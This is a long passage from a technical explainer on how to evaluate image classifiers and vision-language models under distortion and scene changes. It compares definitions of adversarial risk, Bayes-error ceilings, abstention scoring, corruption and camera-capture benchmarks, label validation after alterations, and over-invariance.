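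If the movement is a distortion, no other classifier can do better than 50%. We can pair each positive x with x − 1, for example 0.3 with −0.7. A movement of 0.5 can take both to −0.2, where the classifier has to give a single answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. The same is true of every pair, and the pairs cover the whole range, so any classifier can be made to misclassify at least half of all inputs.

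Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) develop this argument in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative cases. We pair positive cases with negative ones, using each case at most once, and allow a pair only if somebody could alter the two cases until they are identical. If the largest number of pairs is 30, every classifier has a worst-case error of at least 30 out of 200, and some classifier achieves that. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) works out the best pairings for several simple distributions, including uniform distributions on intervals, and *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the bound to more than two classes.

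Real classifiers can be much worse than the bound. When Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the bound for three image datasets, the gap between it and the best robust classifiers of the time grew as they allowed larger alterations, especially for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. So some of a classifier's failures under distortion are unavoidable, but others may be avoidable.

The choice of definition can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. The table compares the perfect classifier with one that always answers "positive".

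| Classifier | Largest movement | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Perfect | 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Always "positive" | 0.6 | 0% | 50% | 80% |

If inputs can move by up to 0.6, an evaluator who uses the corrupted-instance definition will prefer the classifier that ignores its input. That preference is reasonable if somebody can distort every input in the most harmful way, but absurd if the inputs move because the world has changed.

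### A comparison on learned rules

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, rules that output "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. For example, an office might grant a permit to anyone who submits 20 particular documents out of a possible 100. Each application is then a row of 100 entries, with 1 for a document that is present and 0 for a missing one.

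They measured robustness, which here means the average number of entries that somebody must change before the classifier fails. Higher is better. If |h| is the number of features on the classifier's list and |c| the number on the true list, they proved that for random rows of ones and zeros:

- prediction-change robustness is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)
- corrupted-instance robustness is between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2
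- error-region robustness is between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1, or infinite if the two lists are the same

The length of the true list matters only under the error-region definition. An experiment measured its effect using FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, on rows of 100 entries. FIND-S starts with all 100 features on its list and removes any feature missing from a "yes" example. Each run used 7,232 training examples, and there were 500 runs for each length of the true list.

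If the true list has 20 features, only about one random row in a million should get a "yes". The training data almost never contained one, so FIND-S almost always kept all 100 features. Its average error was still below 0.01%, because "no" is nearly always right. It also looked very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, since getting a "yes" would require changing about 50 entries. Under the error-region definition, its robustness was only about 10 changes. A random application has about 10 of the 20 required documents, so adding the other 10 makes "yes" the right answer, but the classifier still answers "no".

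The first two definitions therefore reward this classifier for over-invariance, or failing to respond to a real change. The size of the effect depends on the learning algorithm. With a second algorithm, which kept its lists short, all three measures were nearly the same for true lists of 20 features or more. These are artificial problems with random inputs, so we can infer little from them about photographs or patients. But they show that a classifier can have high accuracy and high robustness to distortion while ignoring the features that matter.

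### Choosing a definition

Other researchers use different names for the same comparisons. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) uses "ball" for the set of inputs within the allowed distance of x. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) names its definitions after losses, which are penalties for error.

| The evaluator compares h(x′) with | Diochnos and colleagues | Gourdeau | Balcan and colleagues |
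|---|---|---|---|
| h(x) | Prediction change | – | Certified robustness |
| c(x) | Corrupted instance | Constant-in-the-ball | Stability loss |
| c(x′) | Error region | Exact-in-the-ball | True label loss |

The prediction-change definition needs no labels, so an evaluator can apply it to live data. It is useful for checking whether harmless alterations such as compression disturb a classifier already known to be accurate. On its own, however, it is weak evidence. Balcan and colleagues point out that a constant function always passes, and a classifier that gets the original input wrong and the altered one right would fail.

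The corrupted-instance definition needs only the original labels, so an evaluator can use it with any labelled dataset. It is the right choice for changes to the record, such as sensor noise, transmission errors and dirt on the lens. Gourdeau considers it suitable for classes that are far apart, such as boats and dogs, but less suitable for handwritten digits, where a small change can turn one digit into another.

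Gourdeau's main objection is that the true rule can have a higher risk than a constant answer. Suppose the true rule is a conjunction of three features, the eight possible inputs are equally likely, and one entry may change. The true rule fails on the input with all three features and on the three inputs missing exactly one, so its risk is 50%. Always answering "no" fails only on the input with all three features, so its risk is 12.5%. This is a strong reason to reject the definition if the changes are real. If they are distortions, however, the result is correct, because a rule that depends on all three features can easily give the wrong answer when any one entry may be false.

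The error-region definition always gives a perfect classifier a perfect score. It suits real changes, such as a patient falling ill or someone rewriting a 7 as a 3. Its disadvantage is that the evaluator needs the true label of x′, which the original dataset does not contain. Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default, and argue that the difficulty of measuring something should not determine how we define it. The argument is good, but the definition is a safe default only if the altered inputs are accurate records of something.

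A compromise is to count only failures where c(x′) = c(x). Balcan and colleagues call this the constrained adversary loss, and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes a similar definition in which a reference classifier stands in for the truth. This compromise suits an evaluator who can generate many alterations and discard those that change the label. The perfect classifier on the number line has a risk of 0% under this definition, because the evaluator discards every movement across zero. But the evaluator also discards the most misleading distortions, such as dust that looks exactly like a tumour, and can no longer tell from the test whether the classifier responds to real changes.

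### When the record no longer contains the answer

A distortion can leave an input's true label unchanged but make it impossible to recover. Suppose a fault overexposes 200 of 1,000 scans until they are completely white. The patients' health has not changed, so each white scan still has a true label. But the white scans are identical, so a classifier has to give them all the same answer. If 40 of these 200 patients have a tumour, the best answer is "healthy", which is right 160 times. Even a classifier that reads the other 800 scans perfectly can't be more than 96% accurate.

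For a target with two possible values, let η(x) be the probability that the truth is positive given the record x. The best answer is the more probable one, and it is wrong with a probability of η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. The average over all records is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve, known as the Bayes error:

lowest possible error = average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

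η is 0.2 for a white scan and 0 or 1 for a readable one, so the lowest possible error is 20% × 0.2, or 4%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) explains that this figure lets us separate a model's shortcomings from the difficulty of the task.

The ceiling also depends on the population. If 100 of the 200 patients with white scans had a tumour, the ceiling would fall to 90%, even with the same fault and the same images. It also depends on whether the distortion is random. In the number-line example, the 50% limit assumes that somebody chooses the most harmful movement for each input. If each number instead moves by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the original rule is wrong only 12.5% of the time. No other rule does better, so the ceiling is 87.5%.

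### Estimating the ceiling

Nobody can observe η directly, but there are several ways to estimate it. One is to show each record to many people and use the share who answer "positive". If 45 of 50 people see an animal in a photograph and 5 see a vehicle, the lowest possible error for that photograph is 10%. The evaluator then averages this figure over all photographs.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study this method in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. With too few readers, the method underestimates the lowest possible error on average. They prove that this bias is less than 0.3 percentage points with about 50 readers for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. But the proof assumes that the readers' answers reflect the true probabilities, and for CIFAR-10 they did not, since the estimated minimum error was higher than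 the 0.05% that an existing model had achieved at telling animals from vehicles.

Ushio and colleagues attribute this to how people labelled the photographs. The original labels in effect describe the full-size photographs, whereas the 50 readers saw versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The model also works from the small versions, so these probably contain information that people can't use. The researchers note that a model's error could also fall below the estimated minimum because the model trained on the test set.

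They propose a correction that needs one true label per record:

1. Sort the records by the share of readers who answered "positive".
2. Replace these shares with the sequence of numbers that fits the true labels most closely without ever decreasing.
3. Use the new numbers as η and calculate the average as before.

This works if the readers rank the records correctly, even if they are too unsure about all of them. For distorted records, the true labels should come from before the distortion or from separate evidence, such as a biopsy.

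A second method is to record the same cases repeatedly. If the evaluator knows the truth from a better instrument, they can check whether a classifier does better with five noisy scans of each patient than with one. An improvement suggests that single scans lack information that the others supply. A lack of improvement does not prove that the classifier has reached the ceiling, because it may be bad at combining scans. Repetition also does not help when every recording has the same fault, as with the contaminated swabs.

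Disagreement among models is a third possible sign of lost information. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, distorted images by known amounts and gave them to four models. In one example, lowering the contrast removed a dog's fur and snout, leaving an outline that could have been a cat's. In another, random specks filled the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it resembled an 8. The true labels are still "dog" and "5", but the images have become ambiguous.

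To isolate the effect of a distortion, researchers can keep only the images that all the models classified correctly before the distortion. With mild artificial frost on CIFAR-10 photographs, the models' answers differed from the true label 10.1% of the time on the full set of images and 2.8% of the time on the images kept. Much of the apparent ambiguity was therefore there before the frost.

Even with the filter, disagreement is an unreliable measure of lost information. Heavy noise led the models to label many more photographs as frogs, and blur had a similar effect for cats. All four models could therefore wrongly agree that a noisy aeroplane is a frog. Islam and colleagues found that mild distortions produced patterns of uncertainty similar to those of human readers. But the human readers had seen the undistorted photographs, so this does not show that people would find the distorted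 images difficult.

A single model's failure is even weaker evidence. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), two models classified the same handwritten digits with added noise. One was right 47.92% of the time and the other 90.30%. Someone who tested only the weaker model might have concluded that the noise had made half the digits unrecognizable. The best available classifier's accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible, so at least about 90% of these digits were still recognizable.

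If we understand the capture process well enough, we can sometimes calculate what is left. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to identify an object from four options. In their fog model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

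share of light = e^(−3.912 × distance / visibility)

The typical distance in the photographs was about 14 metres. With a visibility of 62.5 metres, about 42% of the light from that distance gets through, and the models were nearly as accurate as on clear images. With a visibility of 15.6 metres, about 3% gets through, and at 7.8 metres about 0.1%, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in the stored image. One model's accuracy fell from 99% on clear images to 74% at 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres, and 25% at 3.9 metres, which is the same as guessing. All five models ended up no better than they were with a blank grey image. The calculation suggests that a better model could not have done much more for objects at the typical distance. It is less informative about nearby objects, and the distances are estimates from a computer program.

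### When "cannot tell" is correct

A patient with an all-white scan either has a tumour or does not, so "cannot tell" is never the ground truth, though it can still be the right response. To credit that response, an evaluator needs two labels for each record, one for the truth and one for whether the record contains enough evidence to answer.

A classifier needs stronger evidence to answer when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as referring the case to a doctor. If the classifier's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), compared with 1 for a referral, so it should answer only if p is at least 90%. For the white scans, "healthy" is right 80% of the time, so the correct response is "cannot tell". If a mistake is only three times as bad as a referral, the threshold falls to 67% and the correct response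 is "healthy". The evaluator should set this ratio before the test, because choosing it afterwards would make it easy to excuse a classifier's failures.

"Cannot tell" should not count as correct just because the classifier found a record difficult. If a competent reader or another model can reliably get the answer from the same record, the information is there. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA answered 94% of yes-or-no questions correctly with normal images, and still answered 78% correctly with large parts of the images blacked out. Giving it credit for refusing every question about the blacked-out images would have been too generous. With no image at all, it never chose "unknown" and always answered "no", which was right for half the questions.

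A test also has to penalise unnecessary refusals. In Fauzan and Surya's experiment, one model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 96% of the clear photographs. The benchmark MM-UPD, which *Dr. No* (2026) uses, pairs each answerable question with a similar unanswerable one. Its "dual accuracy" gives credit only if the model answers the first correctly and abstains on the second, so a model that always or never abstains scores zero.

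How the evaluator offers the option to abstain also matters. When visibility fell to 7.8 metres, the four models that had been confident on clear images chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" between 85% and 97% of the time. When the option was "I don't know", one of them chose it only 53% of the time. When the question was whether the object was a particular thing, such as a dog, the same four models abstained at most 10% of the time. In the thickest fog they nearly always answered "no", which is a factual claim about an object they could not see. These were small models, and larger ones may behave differently, but testing any model with a single wording could give badly misleading results.

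The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for abstention. In the thickest fog, three of the four gave an average confidence of at least 90% while they were only guessing. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) reports that instructing models to reject ambiguous images made them much more accurate on the images they still classified. That accuracy needs to be reported with the share of images rejected, since a model can raise it by classifying only the easiest images. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses a harder test, in which models have to detect insufficient evidence without a hint in the prompt.

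Whether a classifier should abstain can also depend on the kind of change it is built to handle. Balcan and colleagues describe a learner that answers only when it can guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the correct label is "positive" for numbers above some threshold and "negative" for numbers below it, but the learner isn't given the threshold. Its training data labels −0.1 negative and 0.2 positive, with nothing in between, so the threshold must lie between them. The learner then receives the input 0.5. If this is an accurate record, the correct label is certainly "positive", however much the world has changed. If the record may be distorted, the original number could have been below 0.2, where the correct label may be "negative", so the guarantee holds only for distortions smaller than 0.3. A learner that has to allow for distortions of up to 0.5 must abstain.

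## Testing with changes that should leave the answer alone

The simplest way to test how a classifier handles changes to records is to alter some records, keep their original labels and count the new errors. The test is valid only if the alterations don't change the correct labels. To be useful, the alterations must also resemble something that happens in practice.

### Corrupting stored images

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a damaged copy of ImageNet's test images that many later tests have imitated. A program applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. This produces 75 damaged versions of each image, and nobody has to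 collect or label new photographs.

The usual score compares a classifier with AlexNet, an early neural network. For each type of corruption:

corruption error = classifier's error rates summed over the five severities / AlexNet's error rates summed over the five severities

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

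A classifier can get a better mCE simply by being more accurate overall. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), therefore adds a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error rate on clean images before dividing. Suppose AlexNet is wrong about 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer network is wrong about 20% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is (60 − 20)/(80 − 40), or 100%, the same as AlexNet's, because fog raises both networks' error rates by 40 points. In real networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the later, more accurate ResNet designs.

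Published scores are not always comparable, since researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

Developers using the 2018 version should also not train on any of the 75 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a classifier handles unfamiliar damage. This rule matters because training on one kind of damage can help with that kind alone. Deep CAMA, for example, learned to handle vertical shifts but not horizontal ones. The rule is hard to enforce today because many developers of large models disclose little about their training data, as Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*.

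A standard list of corruptions may also be a poor match for a particular use. Koddenbrock and colleagues built a program, DeepBench, in which a language model reads a description of the setting and picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list. The model chose artificial clouds for satellite images and warping for pictures of factory products. To check the model's choices, the researchers listed some obviously relevant and some clearly implausible corruptions for each setting. Even a realistic corruption can spoil a test, however. A cloud could completely hide the airport that a classifier is supposed to identify, which would lower the highest accuracy it could achieve.

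### Photographing the same picture again

ImageNet-C damages finished image files, but many real faults occur earlier, when light reaches the camera's sensor. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a test for these faults called ImageNet-ES, where the letters stand for "environment" and "sensor". They put a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a dark room, and followed this procedure for each of 1,000 test pictures:

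1. Show the picture on the screen.
2. Photograph it with the lamps on, and again with them off.
3. In each lighting condition, use 27 combinations of camera settings: three levels of ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), three shutter speeds and three apertures (the width of the lens opening).
4. Take five more photographs with automatic exposure, which lets the camera choose its own settings.
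5. Crop each photograph to the area of the picture.

The test set contained 1,000 × 2 × (27 + 5), or 64,000, photographs. Another 1,000 pictures were photographed for training and development. Three people checked that the photographs matched the originals.

The picture on the screen stays the same, so its label does too. Any difference in accuracy comes from the environment if only the lamps change, and from the sensor if only the camera settings change. We can't separate these two causes with an ordinary collection of dark photographs, where the objects usually differ as well.

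A standard classifier, ResNet-50, identified 86.3% of the original image files correctly. Its accuracy on the photographs was much lower, except with the best settings:

| Camera settings | Lamps on | Lamps off |
|---|---|---|
| Best manual settings | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Automatic exposure | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Worst manual settings | 4.5% | 6.2% |

The settings mattered far more than the lamps, but switching lamps while keeping the same manual settings still changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points across the models tested.

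Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on digitally altered images prepares a classifier for real photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures in several ways:

| Training pictures | Original files | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With heavy digital alterations | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by photographs of the screen | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
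| Both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Heavy digital alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not help on ImageNet-ES. Accuracy there fell by half a point, which is too small a drop to show that the alterations did harm. A developer who looked only at ImageNet-C would have thought the classifier had become more robust in general.

Training on photographs of the screen helped on ImageNet-ES, perhaps partly because they came from the same camera and room as the test images. The experiment covers only one network and a small training set. Another ResNet-50, trained with heavy digital alterations, averaged 61.4% across the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for the plain version. It also had a larger training set, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the alterations.

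### Tracing errors to the camera

These photographs also let us test whether a drop in accuracy comes from the way the camera captures a scene. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. CLIP correctly identified 87.6% of the original files, but only 49.0% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure.

They then chose the camera settings with Lens, a method that Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. Lens photographs the scene at each of the 27 settings and keeps the photograph that a model classifies with the most confidence. This raised CLIP's accuracy to 82.5%, recovering 33 of the 39 lost points. Im and colleagues' own method selects the five photographs whose features are closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then takes a vote. It reached 87.9%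 with a tuned version of CLIP that scored 89.0% on the original files.

CLIP and the picture on the screen stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the recovery. In the causal model, the researchers intervened only on the camera settings, which means capture caused the drop in accuracy.

Fixes applied after capture helped much less. The best of seven methods that adapt a model to its input reached 58.2% accuracy with automatic exposure. When the researchers tried to imitate different exposures by digitally varying hue, saturation and brightness, accuracy fell in 13 of 14 comparisons. Im and colleagues explain that software often cannot recover light that the sensor never measured.

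Lost information can't be the whole explanation, though. On the automatic-exposure photographs, ResNet-50 was right 32.2% of the time and DINOv2-g, a much larger model, 84.3%, so most of the photographs must have contained enough information to identify the object. The 2024 study also found that some of the settings with the highest accuracy produced pictures that people found hard to read, and some of the worst settings produced clear ones, so looking at a few photographs to see whether they seem clear is not a reliable check. Changing the capture process caused the errors, but the operator could fix many of them by changing either the camera settings or the model.

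A screen also emits its own light, so the room's lamps affect it less than they affect most objects, and a flat picture does not interact with light as a solid object does. The 2025 study therefore introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures and six lighting conditions. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 models, which was 90.7% on the original files.

| Choice of camera settings | Screen | Prints |
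|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting, the best overall | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |

Automatic exposure did worse than random settings on the screen but better on the prints. A bright screen in a dark room may be hard for a camera to meter, so the screen results probably exaggerate the weakness of automatic exposure. Lens recovered most of the loss on the screen but less than half of it on the prints. The prints are more realistic than the screen, but they are also flat.

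An evaluator can use the same design without a special studio by pointing the camera at an unchanging scene, varying one setting at a time and checking whether the classifier's answers change.

### Visual severity is a poor guide to harm

Many tests assume that an image that looks worse is harder to classify. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) checked this assumption on 11 vision-language models. It applied 42 alterations at low, medium and high severity, plus seven that are either on or off, for 133 settings in total. The main results are averages over nine of the models.

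On 869 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMBench, severe darkening reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points, while mild "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, reduced it by 8.1 points. Mild glass blur even reduced accuracy more than severe glass blur did, by 7.0 points compared with 4.1 for the Qwen3-VL models.

In 30% of the combinations of model and alteration on MMBench, accuracy did not fall steadily as severity increased. The share was 56% on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions. Some of these reversals are probably noise, because a difference of one question was enough to count and the MMMU-Pro sample had only 532 questions. But glass blur produced the same reversal in several models, so that reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

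A severity scale ranks the versions of one corruption, but "high" fog is not necessarily as severe as "high" blur. It is safer to test every level and, where possible, describe each in physical units such as metres of visibility.

A small drop can also mean that a model wasn't using the image in the first place. To check for this, Saxena and colleagues asked the same questions without images, which lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Turning the images upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on MMBench and 4.2 on MMMU-Pro. The drop on MMMU-Pro was smaller in points, but it was about 35% of the accuracy the images had added, compared with 22% on MMBench.

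### Flips and inverted colours

Upside-down images caused a larger drop than 39 of the 42 alterations did at high severity. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, lowered the MMBench score by 10.1 points, and mirroring the images lowered it by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "spatially fragile".

However, these alterations can change the right answer. If a picture shows a lamp above a table, turning it upside down puts the table above the lamp. Inverting the colours makes a white cat black. Saxena and colleagues used the same questions for every alteration and counted a response as correct only if it matched the original answer. They don't describe removing or relabelling questions whose correct answers had changed.

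Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about pictures, and turning the pictures upside down reverses the right answers to 100 of them. A perfect model answers every question correctly before and after the change. But if the scorer still uses the old answers, it marks 100 of the model's new answers wrong, and the model's accuracy appears to fall by 10 points.

More generally, suppose a model's true accuracy is *a* both before and after the flip, and the flip reverses a share *r* of the answers. If *q* is the chance that a wrong answer to a reversed question matches the old answer, then

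measured accuracy = (1 − r) × a + r × (1 − a) × q

The nine models averaged about 88% on the original MMBench pictures. If 10% of the answers were reversed, their measured accuracy would be between 79.2% and 80.4%, depending on *q*. They would appear to lose about 8 points even if the flip had not affected them. Reversing about 12% to 14% of the answers would account for the entire 10.3-point drop.

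We don't know the actual share, so we can't say how much of the drop was real. Some of it may well have been, since upside-down text, for example, is harder to read. The same problem affects greyscale images and images with swapped colour channels when the question is about colour.

The right answer also depends on whether the question is about the scene or the picture. If somebody mounts a camera upside down, the lamp in the room is still above the table, and a careful observer might notice that the furniture in the picture seems to hang from the ceiling. But the table is now higher in the picture, so the answer to a question about the picture has changed. The question "Which is above?" could be about either.

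### Checking that the answer is still right

We can avoid these errors by checking each combination of alteration and question before the test:

1. Write the question so that its target is clear. In particular, decide whether it is about the scene or the picture.
2. List what the alteration changes, such as position, orientation, colour, size, the number of objects or the legibility of text.
3. List the facts on which the answer depends. If the alteration changes none of them, keep the label. If it changes one in a predictable way, correct the label. If the effect is unpredictable, leave the question out.
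4. Show the altered images to people who have seen neither the originals nor the old answers. Ask them for the answer and whether the image contains enough evidence to give one.
5. Investigate every disagreement with the label. If the image now shows something different and the question is about the picture, correct the label. If only the record has changed and the question is about the scene, keep the label, but report misleading or unreadable images separately.
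6. Run a control in which the images go through the same software with the alteration switched off. This shows whether resizing or saving the files is responsible for part of the drop.
7. Report the estimated share of wrong labels next to the drop in accuracy.

The table applies step 3 to four questions about what a picture shows.

| Alteration | Is there a dog? | What colour is the car? | Which object is higher? | Which object is on the left? |
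|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Greyscale | Keep | Leave out | Keep | Keep |
| Inverted colours | Keep | Correct or leave out | Keep | Keep |
| Vertical flip | Keep | Keep | Reverse | Keep |
| Horizontal flip | Keep | Keep | Keep | Reverse |

If there are too many images to check, the evaluator can take a random sample for each alteration. Suppose reviewers find no wrong labels among 300 images. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, a sample with no errors would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true share is probably below 1%. The alterations should not be pooled, because thousands of harmless noisy images could hide a serious problem with the flipped ones.

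Counting changes in both directions is also useful, because a drop in accuracy shows only the difference between them. When Saxena and colleagues turned the MMBench pictures upside down, 12.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right. Reviewers can start with the answers that several good models changed in the same way, since these may reveal a wrong label.

Even with perfect labels, this kind of test can't detect over-invariance, which requires edits that are meant to change the answer.

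### Irrelevant changes in the scene

A classifier should also keep its answer when the scene changes in a way that doesn't affect the target, for example when there is a new background or an extra object. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, built a test of this kind called Distract-Bench. They added details to charts, mathematical diagrams, photographs and other images. Each detail had to meet three requirements:

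- It has an obvious meaning.
- It is factually correct and looks plausible.
- It is irrelevant to the question, so the answer stays the same.

The detail could also be chosen to suggest a wrong answer. Annotators made 100 examples by hand. A language model then wrote instructions for similar edits, and an image generator carried them out. Human experts checked every result and removed those that broke a rule. The researchers started with 800 images and kept 506 usable pairs, which suggests automatic editing alone would not have been reliable enough.

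All ten models lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 80.0% to 73.7%, a loss of 6.3 points, while five versions of it with extra training in step-by-step reasoning lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points. The newer Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points, and its reasoning version lost 4.0. The reasoning versions were on average about as robust as their base models to ordinary corruptions of the same 506 images, so a test with noise and blur would have missed this weakness.

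The distracting details often appeared in the models' explanations. They appeared in 53% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 9% of its right ones. This suggests that the details caused some of the errors, although explanations may also include more of the picture when a question is hard for the model. A control in which the image generator adds a blank patch would help separate the effect of the detail from any damage done by the editing. Because the researchers allowed details that suggest wrong answers, the results don't measure how often ordinary clutter makes models fail.

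Distractions can also be physically present. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a sticker naming a different object. The sticker changes the scene but not the object. Versions of CLIP trained to resist small, harmful pixel changes averaged only 31.6% on these photographs, worse than standard CLIP.

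Jia and colleagues also generated animal pictures with unusual backgrounds, weather and poses, using instructions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". CLIP identified only 38.25% of the animals correctly. This figure needs more caution because a search program selected instructions that made a classifier fail, and a classifier can also fail because an animal is badly drawn. The search also favoured pictures that CLIP matched with the name of the intended animal, but CLIP's score is not an independent check in a test of CLIP. People would have to confirm that the animals are recognisable.

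The safest way to test the effect of backgrounds may be to photograph the same object in several places. This avoids the visible edges and other traces that editing can leave. The photographer should keep the distance, camera settings and lighting the same, or the test will measure their effects as well.

### From synthetic damage to natural shifts

Developers use synthetic tests partly because they hope that a classifier that withstands artificial damage will also cope with natural differences between datasets. Taori, Dave and colleagues reported in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) that robustness to artificial damage was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural differences. Techniques that helped with the artificial kind often did nothing for the natural kind. The only technique that helped with several natural differences was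 training on more diverse data.

A newer study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), seems more encouraging. It tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and compared their scores on artificially damaged images with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The correlation was 0.759, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

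The results for individual conditions varied widely:

| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow was a good predictor even though it looked different from real snow. An evaluator therefore can't choose a synthetic test by its name or appearance.

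The two studies are easier to reconcile when we look at what they measured. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the models' raw scores, and a better model tends to score higher on every test. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on ordinary images, and each loses 20 points with artificial damage and 30 in real bad weather. Their scores of 40, 50 and 60 with artificial damage correlate perfectly with their scores of 30, 40 and 50 in bad weather, although no model is more robust than another and the artificial test underestimates the loss by a third. Taori and colleagues argue that researchers should control for accuracy on ordinary images when they measure robustness. A high correlation between raw scores can help a developer choose among models, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the chosen model will lose in use.

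Training against one kind of damage may even be associated with worse performance elsewhere. Jia and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that people classify correctly about 90% of the time but that ResNet-50 models had got wrong. The hardened versions of CLIP averaged 34.17%, again below standard CLIP. These versions were trained against worst-case pixel changes, not fog or blur, so we can infer little about ImageNet-C from this result, but it does show that a model described as "robust" may be robust only to the changes its developers had in mind.

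Digital corruptions are still an easy way to find obvious weaknesses. But if a classifier will always receive images from the same camera, a few hundred photographs of known objects taken with that camera would be better evidence than another 75 digital corruptions.

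## Testing with changes that should alter the answer

A classifier is over-invariant if it keeps its old answer when the truth has changed, however well it handles distorted records. A program that labels every photograph "cat" is the extreme case. The opposite fault, over-sensitivity, is changing the answer when the truth has not changed.

### One blind spot can cause both faults

Even a very accurate classifier can have both faults. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial example. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates, which lies either on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. The classifier identifies the sphere by measuring the point's distance from the centre, but it ignores 10 of the coordinates. It still gets nearly 100% of ordinary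 test points right, because those 10 usually contribute very little to the distance.

If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in all the coordinates the classifier ignores, changing one of them to 0.83 moves the point to the outer sphere, because √(1² + 0.83²) is about 1.3. The classifier still computes a distance of 1 and answers "inner", so it is over-invariant. If a point that it classifies correctly as "outer" then moves along the outer sphere to that same place, the correct answer stays "outer" but the classifier's answer changes to "inner", so it is also over-sensitive.

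The two cases involve the same error and differ only in the starting point. In the experiment, changes that preserved the correct answer exposed errors only when they started from outer points, and changes that altered it exposed errors only when they started from inner points. An evaluator who ran only one kind of test would have missed the errors found from the other starting point.

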